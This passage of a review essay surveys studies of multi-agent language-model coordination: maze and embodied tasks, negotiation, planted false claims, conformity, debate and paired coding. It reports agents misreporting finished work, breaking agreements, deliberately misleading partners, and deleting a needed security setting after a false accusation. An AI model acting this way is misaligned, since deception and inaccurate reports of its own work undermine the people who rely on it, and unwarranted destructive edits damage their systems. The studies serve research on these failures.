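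One possible explanation is that duplicated work wastes effort but protects against mistakes. If both agents set out to move a kettle, it will probably get moved. If they divide the work and one falsely reports that the kettle is already in place, neither moves it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe a typical sequence in which an agent plans around an object it has not seen, the pair confirm progress that never happened, and they stop with the task unfinished.

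To test whether messages gave the agents a more similar view of the house, the researchers measured the overlap between the two records with the Jaccard index, this time counting things instead of words. Without messages, the index was 0.92 because both agents explored most of the same places. It was only 0.67 when sending a message used up a turn. The index fell to 0.51 when the records also included everything each agent had heard about from its partner, although this addition should have made them more similar.

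Messages lowered the index because about two-thirds of the items they named were things neither agent had seen. Only 12% were things the sender had seen and the receiver had not. When the researchers left out the items neither agent had seen, messages raised the index by 0.19.

The index exaggerates the disagreement because when a message mentions an object that neither agent has seen, it adds the object to the receiver's record but not to the sender's. Suppose each agent has seen ten things, eight of them in common, which gives an index of 8/12, or 0.67. If the robot then mentions three things that neither has seen, the humanoid's record grows to 13 and the index drops to 8/15, or 0.53. But the robot presumably believes those three things exist too, so the agents may agree with each other and both be wrong. The drop is therefore better evidence of unfounded messages than of diverging beliefs.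 Some of the unseen items were things the agents expected to find rather than inventions.

Messages could work well, as in a task where the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot asked the humanoid to wait for a report, and the humanoid replied with what it was waiting for and what it would do next. The robot then reported which counter the pineapple was on and what to place beside it. The pair completed the whole task, compared with a third of it when they could not talk. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so the overall drop may differ in size for newer ones.

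### Three directors and one builder

A group of more than two agents can fail to make progress even when each message is sensible. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three directors guided a builder who could not see the target, a structure of 21 to 25 coloured blocks. Each director saw only one side of it. On each of 20 turns, one to three directors spoke, and the builder then placed a block, removed one or asked for clarification. The directors' views could conflict even when each director described its own correctly. For example, a long block looks long from the side and short from the end.

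Fifteen models were tested as directors, with GPT-4o mini always as the builder. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a progress score of 0.68 out of 1. Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.63, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.29. On average, the seven proprietary models scored 0.39 and the eight open ones 0.53. But a model judge rated the proprietary models higher for their private reasoning and their messages.

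Nath and colleagues attribute much of this difference to "correction spirals". Directors with low scores kept asking the builder to remove blocks, even early on, when there was little to correct. Each director might notice a different fault from its own side, and the builder had to choose which to fix. In games directed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the builder removed a block on 40% of turns, about 27 percentage points more often than necessary. Across the 15 models, unnecessary removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress, though some relationship is expected because any removal uses up one of only 20 turns.

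The design may also favour vague directors. The researchers gave the builder a short list of moves that would bring the structure closer to the target, to keep the builder's mistakes out of the results. A builder that ignored the directors and picked from the list would make steady progress, while one that followed a detailed but mistaken request would not. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score is therefore weak evidence that it communicates worse than Mistral 7B.

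The turn limit also rules out the kind of repair people use. In a recorded session of the human version, a group took 23 conversational turns to settle a single move, more than a CRAFT group gets for the whole structure. *ECHO* (2026) has since used CRAFT to train a builder to ask the directors questions when it cannot tell which move they mean.

### Failed grounding or the ordinary cost of dividing a task

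The maze study offers the best evidence that grounding matters, because its researchers measured grounding as well as performance. They had models label about 2,600 conversations from 53 pairings and gave each conversation a grounding score. Pairs got credit for agreeing on the start and the goal, sharing their maps, and combining them early. Pairings with higher grounding scores tended to get further through the maze (correlation 0.69). Planning more than three moves ahead was also associated with better results, but only in pairs that had done some of this grounding.

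Stronger models tend to do all of these things, and the researchers controlled for strength only by sorting models into three groups. Partners who share a map are also passing on facts, which they would have to do even if they never misunderstood each other. The correlation therefore can't separate grounding from the other work the task requires.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the solo and paired tasks. The solo agent wrote out a full route and could then revise it. The pair had to agree on one move at a time and remember where they were, usually over 20 to 40 messages. The instructions also described the game as timed and told everyone to "hurry up", which could discourage a pair from checking. Conversation length is an unlikely cause, since the messages were short and failed games seldom reached the 50-message limit.

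A stricter baseline would have one agent hold both half-maps and write one move per message. Any remaining gap would then come from having two agents. Giving both agents the same coordinate system beforehand would show how much of that gap comes from mismatched conventions.

Later models still show the gap in some settings. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-nano, on a version of the maze task. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it could see everything, but almost none when two copies each saw half and could write freely to each other. This version was harder than the original because the agents had only a few rounds of messages and limited room to reason, and every move had to be right. A pair that chose correctly 80% of the time would get through a ten-move maze only about 11% of the time.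 GPT-5.4-nano is also a small model, and small models had large gaps in the original study too. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5's results suggest that the original mazes would be too easy for them.

Shi and colleagues also explain how two agents can agree without combining what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob have to answer yes or no. Alice's evidence makes yes 70% likely, so she says yes. Bob takes her answer into account, and his own evidence lowers the probability to 55%, so he also says yes and they stop. If Bob had given his probability, Alice could have worked out what his evidence was, because the opposite evidence would have given 85%. Bob's evidence, together with another fact that only Alice knew, would have lowered the probability to 45%, making no the better answer. In the puzzle the researchers analyse, agents that exchange only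 answers miss the best choice a quarter of the time.

Sending probabilities helps only if they are calibrated, meaning that moves an agent calls 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. In the mazes, the probabilities that models stated were mostly no more useful to the partner than just the chosen move. The researchers trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the probabilities before they reached the partner, which at least doubled the success rate after four rounds.

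But much of that gain may have little to do with communication. The start was always at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests this model could make some use of its partner's uncertainty.

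## Agreeing too soon and not keeping to what was agreed: negotiation and false-claim experiments

The agents in those puzzles shared a goal, so neither could gain from the other's loss. When each agent has its own interests, or when one is misinformed, agreeing too quickly can do more harm. An agent may accept a poor plan or a false claim without enough evidence (overconfident uptake). It may also agree and then do something else.

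### Dividing a shared pool

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied both problems with a negotiation game. In each four-round game, two agents bought resources from a shared pool, such as ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold. Each agent had its own budget and three private projects, which turned particular mixes of resources into points. The agents could send up to five messages each before they bought anything. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded what the pool held, both scored zero for that round.

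Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, some with copies of themselves and some with each other. The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflicted. They measured this by dividing the most points a pair could earn together by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole pool to itself. If each could earn 18 points alone but the two could earn only 18 between them, the ratio is 0.5, the strongest conflict in the study. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best result in the same round.

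Pairs asked for more than the pool held in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% under the strongest conflict. Sometimes they did so after agreeing on a split that fitted. In one recorded round, an agent had a project that used five wood and one stone and earned nine points. It proposed a split, and its partner accepted:

| | Proposer | Partner | Total | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, as agreed | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
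| Stone, as agreed | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Wood, as requested | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Stone, as requested | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The agreed split would have earned each agent nine points. But when it was time to buy, the proposer calculated that ten wood would let it run its project twice, so it asked for ten, and both agents scored zero. Its private reasoning recalled that the partner would take "around 5-8 stone as discussed" but left out the two units of wood. Yao and colleagues call this failure "proposer amnesia" and incorrectly write that the reasoning did not refer to the agreement.

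### What three comparisons rule out

The researchers checked three possible reasons a pair might do badly: the models can't work out a good split, they don't talk enough, or they don't know what the partner needs.

The researchers kept only scenarios in which every model, working alone and shown both agents' projects, found a best split in a single attempt. The models could therefore do the arithmetic, although a model that solves a problem once may not solve it every time.

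Under the strongest conflict, pairs that could send messages earned 63.2% of the best possible joint total, compared with 18.0% for pairs that couldn't. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, the figures were 87.2% and 56.8%. Agents with compatible goals still had to coordinate, because several plans could suit each agent and there wasn't enough supply for every combination of plans.

To test the last explanation, the researchers ran 120 games in which Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini saw each other's projects before they started talking.

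| Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint total earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits that missed the best result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Incompatible beliefs about the game | 37.5% | 1.0% |
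| Commitments abandoned | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The agents almost stopped misunderstanding each other's needs, and they earned more. But they didn't reach the best joint result any more often, and they broke their commitments nearly as often as before. Yao and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is in forming a joint plan and carrying it out.

That conclusion is weaker for the games with conflict. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own reward, so an agent that missed the best joint total may have been following instructions. The games with compatible goals are better evidence, because the best joint result is also the best result for each agent. In those games, the rate fell from 69.4% to 64.4% when the agents could see each other's projects. The agents may also have needed information they weren't given in the trial. In a further 12 games, the researchers also revealed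 how each agent earned its reward, and pairs reached the best joint result in 64.6% of rounds.

### Accepting, repeating and abandoning plans

In 12.9% of rounds, an agent told its partner how much of a resource to take, usually in its opening message, before either side had explained its needs. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. The researchers interpret this as settling too early for something that looks good enough, and say it led to poor outcomes more often than not.

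Their figures support this only for games in which the projects changed every round, where about 41% of accepted proposals led to the best joint result. When the projects stayed the same, the figure was 52%, and for first-round proposals it was 60%. Pairs reached the best result in about 52% of all rounds, so accepting an early proposal was often no worse than whatever else they did. Just under half of equal splits, which the researchers describe as a lazy form of fairness, missed the best result, about the same share as for all rounds.

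The evidence on repeating poor plans is clearer. Pairs repeated their plan 29.2% of the time after a round that earned something but less than it could have, compared with 0.6% after a round in which they had asked for too much and scored zero. Both agents could tell from a zero that something was wrong, but not from a mediocre score, especially as neither could see what the other had earned.

A shared history could make this worse. In some games the researchers cleared one agent's context after every round, so it had no memory of its partner. GPT-5 mini generally did worse without this memory. Qwen 3.5 Flash did better when goals were compatible, because it had to negotiate from scratch. Pairs of Qwen agents with their history intact repeated a poor plan in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's context had been cleared. The pairs with intact histories relied on precedent,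 which is a kind of common ground, without checking whether the earlier plan was good.

A model judge found abandoned commitments in 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of the rounds where requests exceeded supply. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds (a kappa of 0.63). But its instructions were so broad that an agent that said it was "leaning toward focusing on stone" and then bought something else could count as having broken a commitment, even if its partner had never replied. The figures therefore include changes of mind as well as broken agreements.

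In 81.7% of games, the pair reached the best joint result in at least one of the four rounds. When partners kept their shared history, they first reached it after 1.6 rounds on average. After a round that scored zero, pairs earned points in the next round 83.3% of the time, so they could clearly repair a failure once they knew about it. The 81.7% is a lenient measure, though, because a pair that reached the best result at random in half its rounds would do so at least once in 94% of games.

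Under strong conflict, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini did better together than two copies of either model. The mixed pair earned 79.8% of the best joint total, compared with 68.2% for pairs of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for pairs of Sonnet. In most of the description games, mixed pairs did worse than matched ones, and different models had trouble with each other's wording. Here the partners had plain names for everything and had to settle who would give way.

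### Misunderstanding or self-interest

An agent may break an agreement because it has lost track of what was agreed, or in order to get more. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't fully separate these two explanations.

When an agreed split uses up all of a resource, an agent that takes more than its share scores zero unless its partner takes less. A selfish agent that predicted its partner would keep the agreement would therefore keep it too. Selfishness alone can't explain the round with the wood, because the proposer could only lose by asking for ten. It must have failed to account for its partner's two units or predicted that the partner wouldn't buy them.

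In another game, self-interest and error both played a part. Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take six stone and leave four, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed. Qwen then noticed that it could earn 27 points by taking all ten. It announced this in its last message and added that Sonnet could use "the remaining stone", although there would be none. The announcement also came too late, because Sonnet had already bought its four.

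In a third case, an agent seems to have misled its partner deliberately. It wrote in its private notes that the partner had lied in the previous round and couldn't be trusted again. It then said publicly that it was leaning toward one resource but bought two others, and the pair scored zero. These agents may have understood each other's words, but they had no reason to believe them. That is a different problem from grounding and needs a different solution, such as a penalty for breaking a promise.

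The study did not include people, so it can't show whether human negotiators would have kept their agreements more often. It also did not include the strongest models available.

### False claims from a teammate

Teammates have fewer reasons than negotiators to doubt each other, so a false claim may go unchallenged. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's context and followed it through a team working on software or data tasks. A model judge marked each later response by the team as influenced if it endorsed the statement or relied on it. The share of influenced responses was 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, 20.7% for Qwen 3.5 35B and 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test with Llama, more plausible falsehoods spread further.

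In the other 82% of responses from GPT-4.1 mini's teams, a teammate may have ignored the claim or had no occasion to use it, rather than challenging it. All the models were also small or old by late 2026.

Challenges are hard to count because an agent that reports an error has to mention it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent had instructions naming the wrong destination and airport. The judge penalised agents for pointing out their teammate's mistake. Such scoring would make a team that repairs errors look worse than one that overlooks them.

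Repetition can keep agents believing a false claim once they have accepted it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents falsely said that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had believed this and asked the same agent again. With the whole conversation in its context, the agent gave the false answer 58% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers removed the one message that seemed to matter most, 2% when they removed a selected set of messages that repeated the claim, and 41% when they removed the same number of messages at random.

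So correcting the original message may not be enough. If three agents have already passed a claim on, their copies can still support belief in it after the first agent has withdrawn it.

### Repetition without a speaker

Researchers often say that an agent conforms when it gives up a correct answer under pressure from others, by analogy with people who go along with a group. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether the group was necessary. They had six small open models answer multiple-choice questions, inserted some text, and asked again. In the main conditions, the text stated the same wrong answer six times, and only its supposed source differed between conditions.

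| Text between the two attempts | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from named peers who sound fairly sure | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models gave up most of their correct answers even when nobody had disagreed with them. Adding anonymous people made them slightly less likely to change, and only experts had a clear extra effect. The repeated text had to name one of the available answers to have this effect. When it named an option that didn't exist, the models changed only 15.2% of their correct answers.

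Deferring to a partner means treating the partner as someone who might know something. These models mostly responded to a sentence in their context, whoever it came from, so their agreement shouldn't be described simply as deference. They responded to true sentences too, and repeating the right answer without attributing it to a speaker corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers.

The largest of these models had nine billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model of 2026, so the percentages probably don't apply to leading models. But an experiment that measures how often agents yield to their peers still needs a control condition with the same words and no peers. Without one, researchers may mistake the effect of repetition for social pressure.

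### When giving way is right

An agent must be able to change its answer to be a useful partner, but debate experiments show that changing it can help or hurt. In these experiments, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents sometimes abandon correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that a prompt rewarding correctness did not make this less frequent.

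In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran 6,925 debates on exam questions, each between three copies of one of 14 models. Discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one 253 times, and more than half of these reversals began in the first round. Keeping the first majority would have prevented 251 of them, but it would also have prevented discussion from correcting a wrong majority in 804 cases.

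How often agents change their minds is a poor measure of whether they do so for good reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama's panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet's lost 2.2%.

Some of the corrections might have come from trying the question again, without help from the other copies. Li and colleagues tested this for models that reason step by step, and found that copies revising privately ended with fewer correct answers than copies that debated. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found instead that copies correcting themselves in isolation do better than copies in an unguided debate. It also distinguishes conformity from other ways that peers' messages can degrade reasoning, such as disturbing a model by changing its context. Whether debate helps on balance seems to depend on the model and the set-up. Either way,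 a changed answer is not by itself a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy.

### Polite agreement and agreement that changes action

In MT-PingEval's chess game, two agents work out whose position came earlier. Eisenstein and colleagues used a model judge, which found uncritical agreement or acceptance of false or unsupported premises in 16% to 20% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro apologised in about a fifth of its games. An apology in this game can be only politeness, with no change in what the player believes or does. In a game between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one player apologised for having "misspoken" about a bishop and then repeated the same claim about it.

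The researchers also examined cases where one player suggested an answer before committing to it. The models did not reject most wrong suggestions, even though the suggestions that partners accepted were right at least 90% of the time, as the last section reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted wrong suggestions at about the rate expected by chance, and Flash accepted them more often than that.

Both results can be true because most suggestions were right. Suppose players make 100 suggestions, of which 85 are right, and their partners accept 80 of the right ones and 8 of the 15 wrong ones. Then 91% of the accepted suggestions are right, even though the partners accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The models accepted right suggestions far more often than wrong ones, but they were still poor at catching a partner's mistakes.

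More dangerously, an agent can also dispute a claim and still act on it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that was already correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The evidence needed to check the claim was somewhere the agents couldn't look, such as a supplier's system, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The researchers used a model to judge whether the agent had accepted the blame, and measured damage by counting how many of a fixed set of checks the finished work now failed.

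| Model, running in Claude Code | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The two Claude models seldom accepted the blame, but they damaged the work more than twice as often as they accepted blame. In well over half of the runs where Opus 5 damaged the work, it had first cited the evidence that the work was sound. In one task, a senior colleague blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that the site needed the setting for secure connections, but deleted the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

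When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent framework, Hermes, it accepted the blame more often (in 54.9% of runs, up from 41.0%) but damaged the work just as often as before. Someone who judged the agent only by its replies would have wrongly concluded that the new framework made it more pliable.

Every accusation in this benchmark was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would do no damage. The damage rates can't show whether an agent that rejected these accusations would also fix a real fault. The accusations were also scripted, so an agent that asked for evidence would get no answer. An orchestrator that wrongly blames a subagent could answer, and might discover its own mistake in doing so.

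## Two coding agents on one codebase

Shared software is a good test of mutual understanding because two agents can each do their own part correctly and the combined program can still fail. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) had pairs of agents with equal standing work on real code. They could message each other freely, but had no orchestrator to settle disagreements. It is the most realistic experiment so far on grounding between equals.

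### Two features that touch the same code

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each must add a different feature without seeing the description of its partner's. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing code that includes both and passes every test, but the features usually require changes in the same place. For example, Jinja, a library for filling in templates, has a function that groups items by an attribute such as city. One agent must add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" are grouped together, and the other must add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same list of inputs at the top of the function.

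Each agent edits its own copy of the code and can't see the other's. Either can send a message at any time, and the software adds it to the recipient's context at the next step. When both have finished, a program merges their changes with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. If both agents changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict. The program then tries keeping both sets of lines and finally has a small model resolve any trivial conflicts. A pair passes only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent implements both features.

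### How much the pairs lost

| Model | One agent passed | Two agents passed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

The paper gives three different figures for the loss: an average of 30% in its summary, about 50% for the leading models, and an average of 41% in an appendix. The counts behind the table explain most of the difference. Across all five models, single agents passed 1,039 tasks and pairs passed 558, which is 46% fewer, or a drop of 15 percentage points. The 41% gives each difficulty level equal weight, however many tasks it contains. With that weighting, every model lost at least 32%. "About 50%" rounds up the drops for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The 30% doesn't match any of these averages,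 and Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%" in a revised version from October 2026.

The revision also reports that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with about three in ten for agents. The difficulty of dividing and merging work therefore doesn't explain the agents' results by itself. Pairs of the best models still failed about half the time when each agent could implement its own feature alone, so weak coding doesn't fully explain the failures either.

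In a trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is likely when more features have to work at once. If each agent had its own feature and an independent 83% chance of getting it right, two agents would succeed 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The decline was steeper than that, which suggests that coordination also got harder. However, the tasks came from only three sets and were much easier than the benchmark as a whole.

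### Agreeing where to edit but not what the code should do

Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs that couldn't send messages. With Git's standard merge alone, pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 20.4% of tasks when they could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. After the two more forgiving merge steps, they passed 27.9% either way. Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messaging, but averaged over the five models, their success rate was half a percentage point lower with it than without it, which is not a significant difference.

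The researchers say agents failed because they agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In the Jinja task, the two agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The option for "CA" and "ca" was supposed to be off by default, and the agent responsible for it said so, but its partner later reported that it was on by default. Neither agent commented on the difference, and the pair failed. The report was good evidence of a misunderstanding, which a person who noticed it would normally have repaired.

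Two features of the experiment probably strengthened this pattern. The merging program can automatically fix many conflicts over where edits go, so messages that only prevented such conflicts added little. The agents were also instructed to "prevent any merge conflicts" and to give exact line ranges, but had no instruction to agree on defaults or behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't discuss what the code should do.

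Merged code can also fail when the agents' edits don't overlap. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes the service faster by storing copies of prices it has already looked up, and changes the existing update function to delete outdated copies. The other agent adds a function that updates many prices at once but does not delete the outdated copies. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the service still returns 100.

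Xia and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure by changing functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old versions. The combined code worked in 3 of 108 runs. When GPT-5.5 first received a short, accurate description of the change, it worked in 89 of 108. A message about meaning can therefore be very effective if it is correct and arrives in time. However, the researchers supplied the description, and the change it covered was already complete. Agents working at the same time would have to write such messages themselves, about unfinished code.

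These failures may be much rarer in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues found only one such failure in 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes. Human reviewers had already approved those changes and may have removed any clashes. CooperBench has the opposite bias, because its designers chose features that overlap.

### A plan ignored, a promise broken and a question unanswered

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause.

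In 42% of the runs, an agent received its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In one run, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said exactly where it would put its code. Although B's message was in A's context, A wrote its part without allowing for B's code, and the merge failed.

In 32% of cases, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent told its partner that it would add a check at the start of a function, on lines 100 to 104, and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code, but the partner had assumed it was there in its own work. The partner couldn't verify the report because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

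The remaining 26% were breakdowns in the conversation itself. For example, an agent trying to resolve a conflict without losing any functionality asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and both continued with assumptions that might be incompatible. The question probably wasn't lost, since the software delivers every message automatically. The partner may have ignored it or already finished its work.

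With only 50 runs, the ranking of these causes is uncertain, and the true share of ignored plans could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The causes also call for different solutions, because an unanswered question is a failure of grounding, while an agent can break a promise it fully understood.

### Did asking questions help?

Pairs that avoided merge conflicts sent 2.04 messages about plans for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.31. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which the first message contained a plan and 51.5% of runs in which it didn't. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers, 32.6 per run compared with 22.5.

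Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a symptom of trouble and not a cure. It is plausible that they are a symptom, since agents whose work overlaps more have more to ask about. But that overlap could also cause more conflicts, so the comparison can't show that asking is useless. The researchers did check that early plans were associated with fewer conflicts at most levels of difficulty, but they measured difficulty by how often single agents failed, not by how much the two features overlapped.

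The ratio has other problems. It can fall because a pair made fewer plans, even if it asked no more questions. It also counts questions that nobody answered, which could hardly have helped, and it predicts merge conflicts, not whether the final code worked. Some questions were very useful. In some successful runs, an agent asked its partner to choose between two complete plans, each stating what both agents would do, and the partner picked one.

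The link between early plans and fewer conflicts may not hold in other set-ups. The CooperBench project later examined GPT-5.5 teams with a lead agent and a member, and found conflicts in 81% of the teams that divided up the work early and 71% of those that didn't. To test whether questions help, researchers would need to vary them directly, for example by guaranteeing some pairs quick answers.

### Does training make agents distrust their partners?

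Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents ignore their partners' plans partly because of how developers train them. Models learn to resist claims they can't verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them. But when an agent works on a separate copy of the code, its partner can't verify its claims. If it says "I added the handler at line 50", the partner looks at line 50 of its own copy and finds no handler. The researchers call this the trust paradox.

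They present it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. A simpler explanation is that each agent also has to get its own copy working. An agent's program crashes if it calls a function that exists only in the partner's copy, so the agent may leave the call out even if it fully believes its partner.

Agents in other experiments showed little sign of being too suspicious. Those in the negotiation game often accepted a partner's early proposals, and GPT-5.6 Sol often damaged correct work after a false accusation. More trust would also not have helped the agent whose partner falsely reported that a check was finished, because that agent needed a way to verify the report.

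### Has the gap narrowed?

The project has since published results for GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in the original paper. These results suggest that pairs do much better when they can see each other's code, but not when they can only talk.

| GPT-5.5 on the same 50 tasks | Passed |
|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 |
| One agent with both features | 24 |
| Two agents with a shared Git repository | 28 |
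| Lead and member with a task list and a shared scratchpad | 31 |
| Lead and member without the scratchpad | 15 |

The pairs with only messages are closest to the original experiment, although the agents ran in a different framework. These pairs still passed only about half as many tasks as one agent. Scores from 50 tasks can vary by about seven percentage points by chance, so only the large differences in the table are reliable. On the full set of tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports success rates of 51% for pairs with a shared repository, 56% for one agent, and 61% for a lead and member.

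Access to a partner's code may help mainly because it lets one agent combine both agents' work. On the full set, only 13% of the pairs with a shared repository submitted different changes that merged cleanly. Another 32% submitted identical changes, and the other 56% submitted changes that conflicted, so the program tested only one agent's version. Since 51% of pairs passed, a single agent's version must often have contained both features. In the lead-and-member teams, the lead combines the work, and it typically worked for another two minutes after the member finished.

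Agents that can see each other's code can still make incompatible changes. In a separate set of lead-and-member runs, *CooperBench* (2026) found that 22 of 40 teams whose changes merged without a conflict still failed the tests, for instance because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. *CodeCRDT* (2025) takes automatic merging further by letting agents edit one shared document at the same time, but it still reports semantic conflicts at a rate of 5–10%.

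The most detailed follow-up is *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It used requests that could plausibly come from two people who don't know about each other. In some tasks, the requests require conflicting edits to the same code, although a careful solution can satisfy both. In others, the agents write separate parts that have to fit together.

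| Share of tasks Claude Opus 4.8 passed | Incompatible edits | Parts that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that could send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Best result with messages and set times to compare plans | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents that also knew each other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents taking turns on the same code | 54% | 77% |

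Six combinations of other models and agent frameworks showed the same general pattern. The gap therefore remains large when agents change the same code at the same time, and is smaller when they only have to agree on how their parts connect. Nobody has yet published comparable results for the strongest models of late 2026.

The Opus 4.8 agents were better than the CooperBench agents at choosing what to discuss. Most of the Opus agents' conversations were about the code they shared, and 59% of the conversations about incompatible edits reached a concrete agreement. But 61% of the runs with such an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Agents would agree on a design and then both write the code for it, with slightly different wording. They had settled what the code should do but not who should write it, which is the reverse of the Jinja case.

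The agents also failed to read about a third of the messages they received, and they read only about a fifth before they began editing. They had to run a command to check for messages, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. An orchestrator therefore can't assume that an agent has read the messages sent to it.

Agents that knew their partner's request did much better, but Mediratta and colleagues also told these agents that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards. They also gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a reply. Any of these differences could have contributed to the improvement.

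### Promises that a partner can check

Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents back up their promises with something their partner can check. For example, an agent could paste the line that defines a function's name and inputs, or test the merged code before saying it is safe.

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes a small trial in which two GPT-5.5 agents took turns. The first left behind a short program that tested its feature, and the second had to keep that test passing while it added its own feature. On 14 tasks where the second agent often broke the first one's work, successes rose from 5 to 8, and all three gains came from fixing that fault. On two other sets of tasks, successes fell from 9 to 8 out of 14 and from 5 to 4 out of 10. The gains are weak evidence because the researchers designed the remedy after studying failures on the first set and ran each condition only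 once. When agents worked at the same time, similar tests raised successes only from 2 to 3 out of 14.

A test like this doesn't depend on how either agent interprets the other's words. In the Jinja task, a short test checking that "CA" and "ca" are grouped together by default would have exposed the misunderstanding. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and the agent that made the service store copies of prices might not have thought to test a function that didn't exist yet.

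Developers can also have software enforce agreements about which code each agent will edit. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a system in which agents reserve the code they intend to change. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling, and points out that a schedule helps only if it predicts the edits accurately and the agents keep to it. Edits are difficult to predict. When a planner in the *CooperAgents* trials divided tasks by region of code, 12 of 14 merges still conflicted, because nobody knew exactly which lines an agent would change until it had written them.

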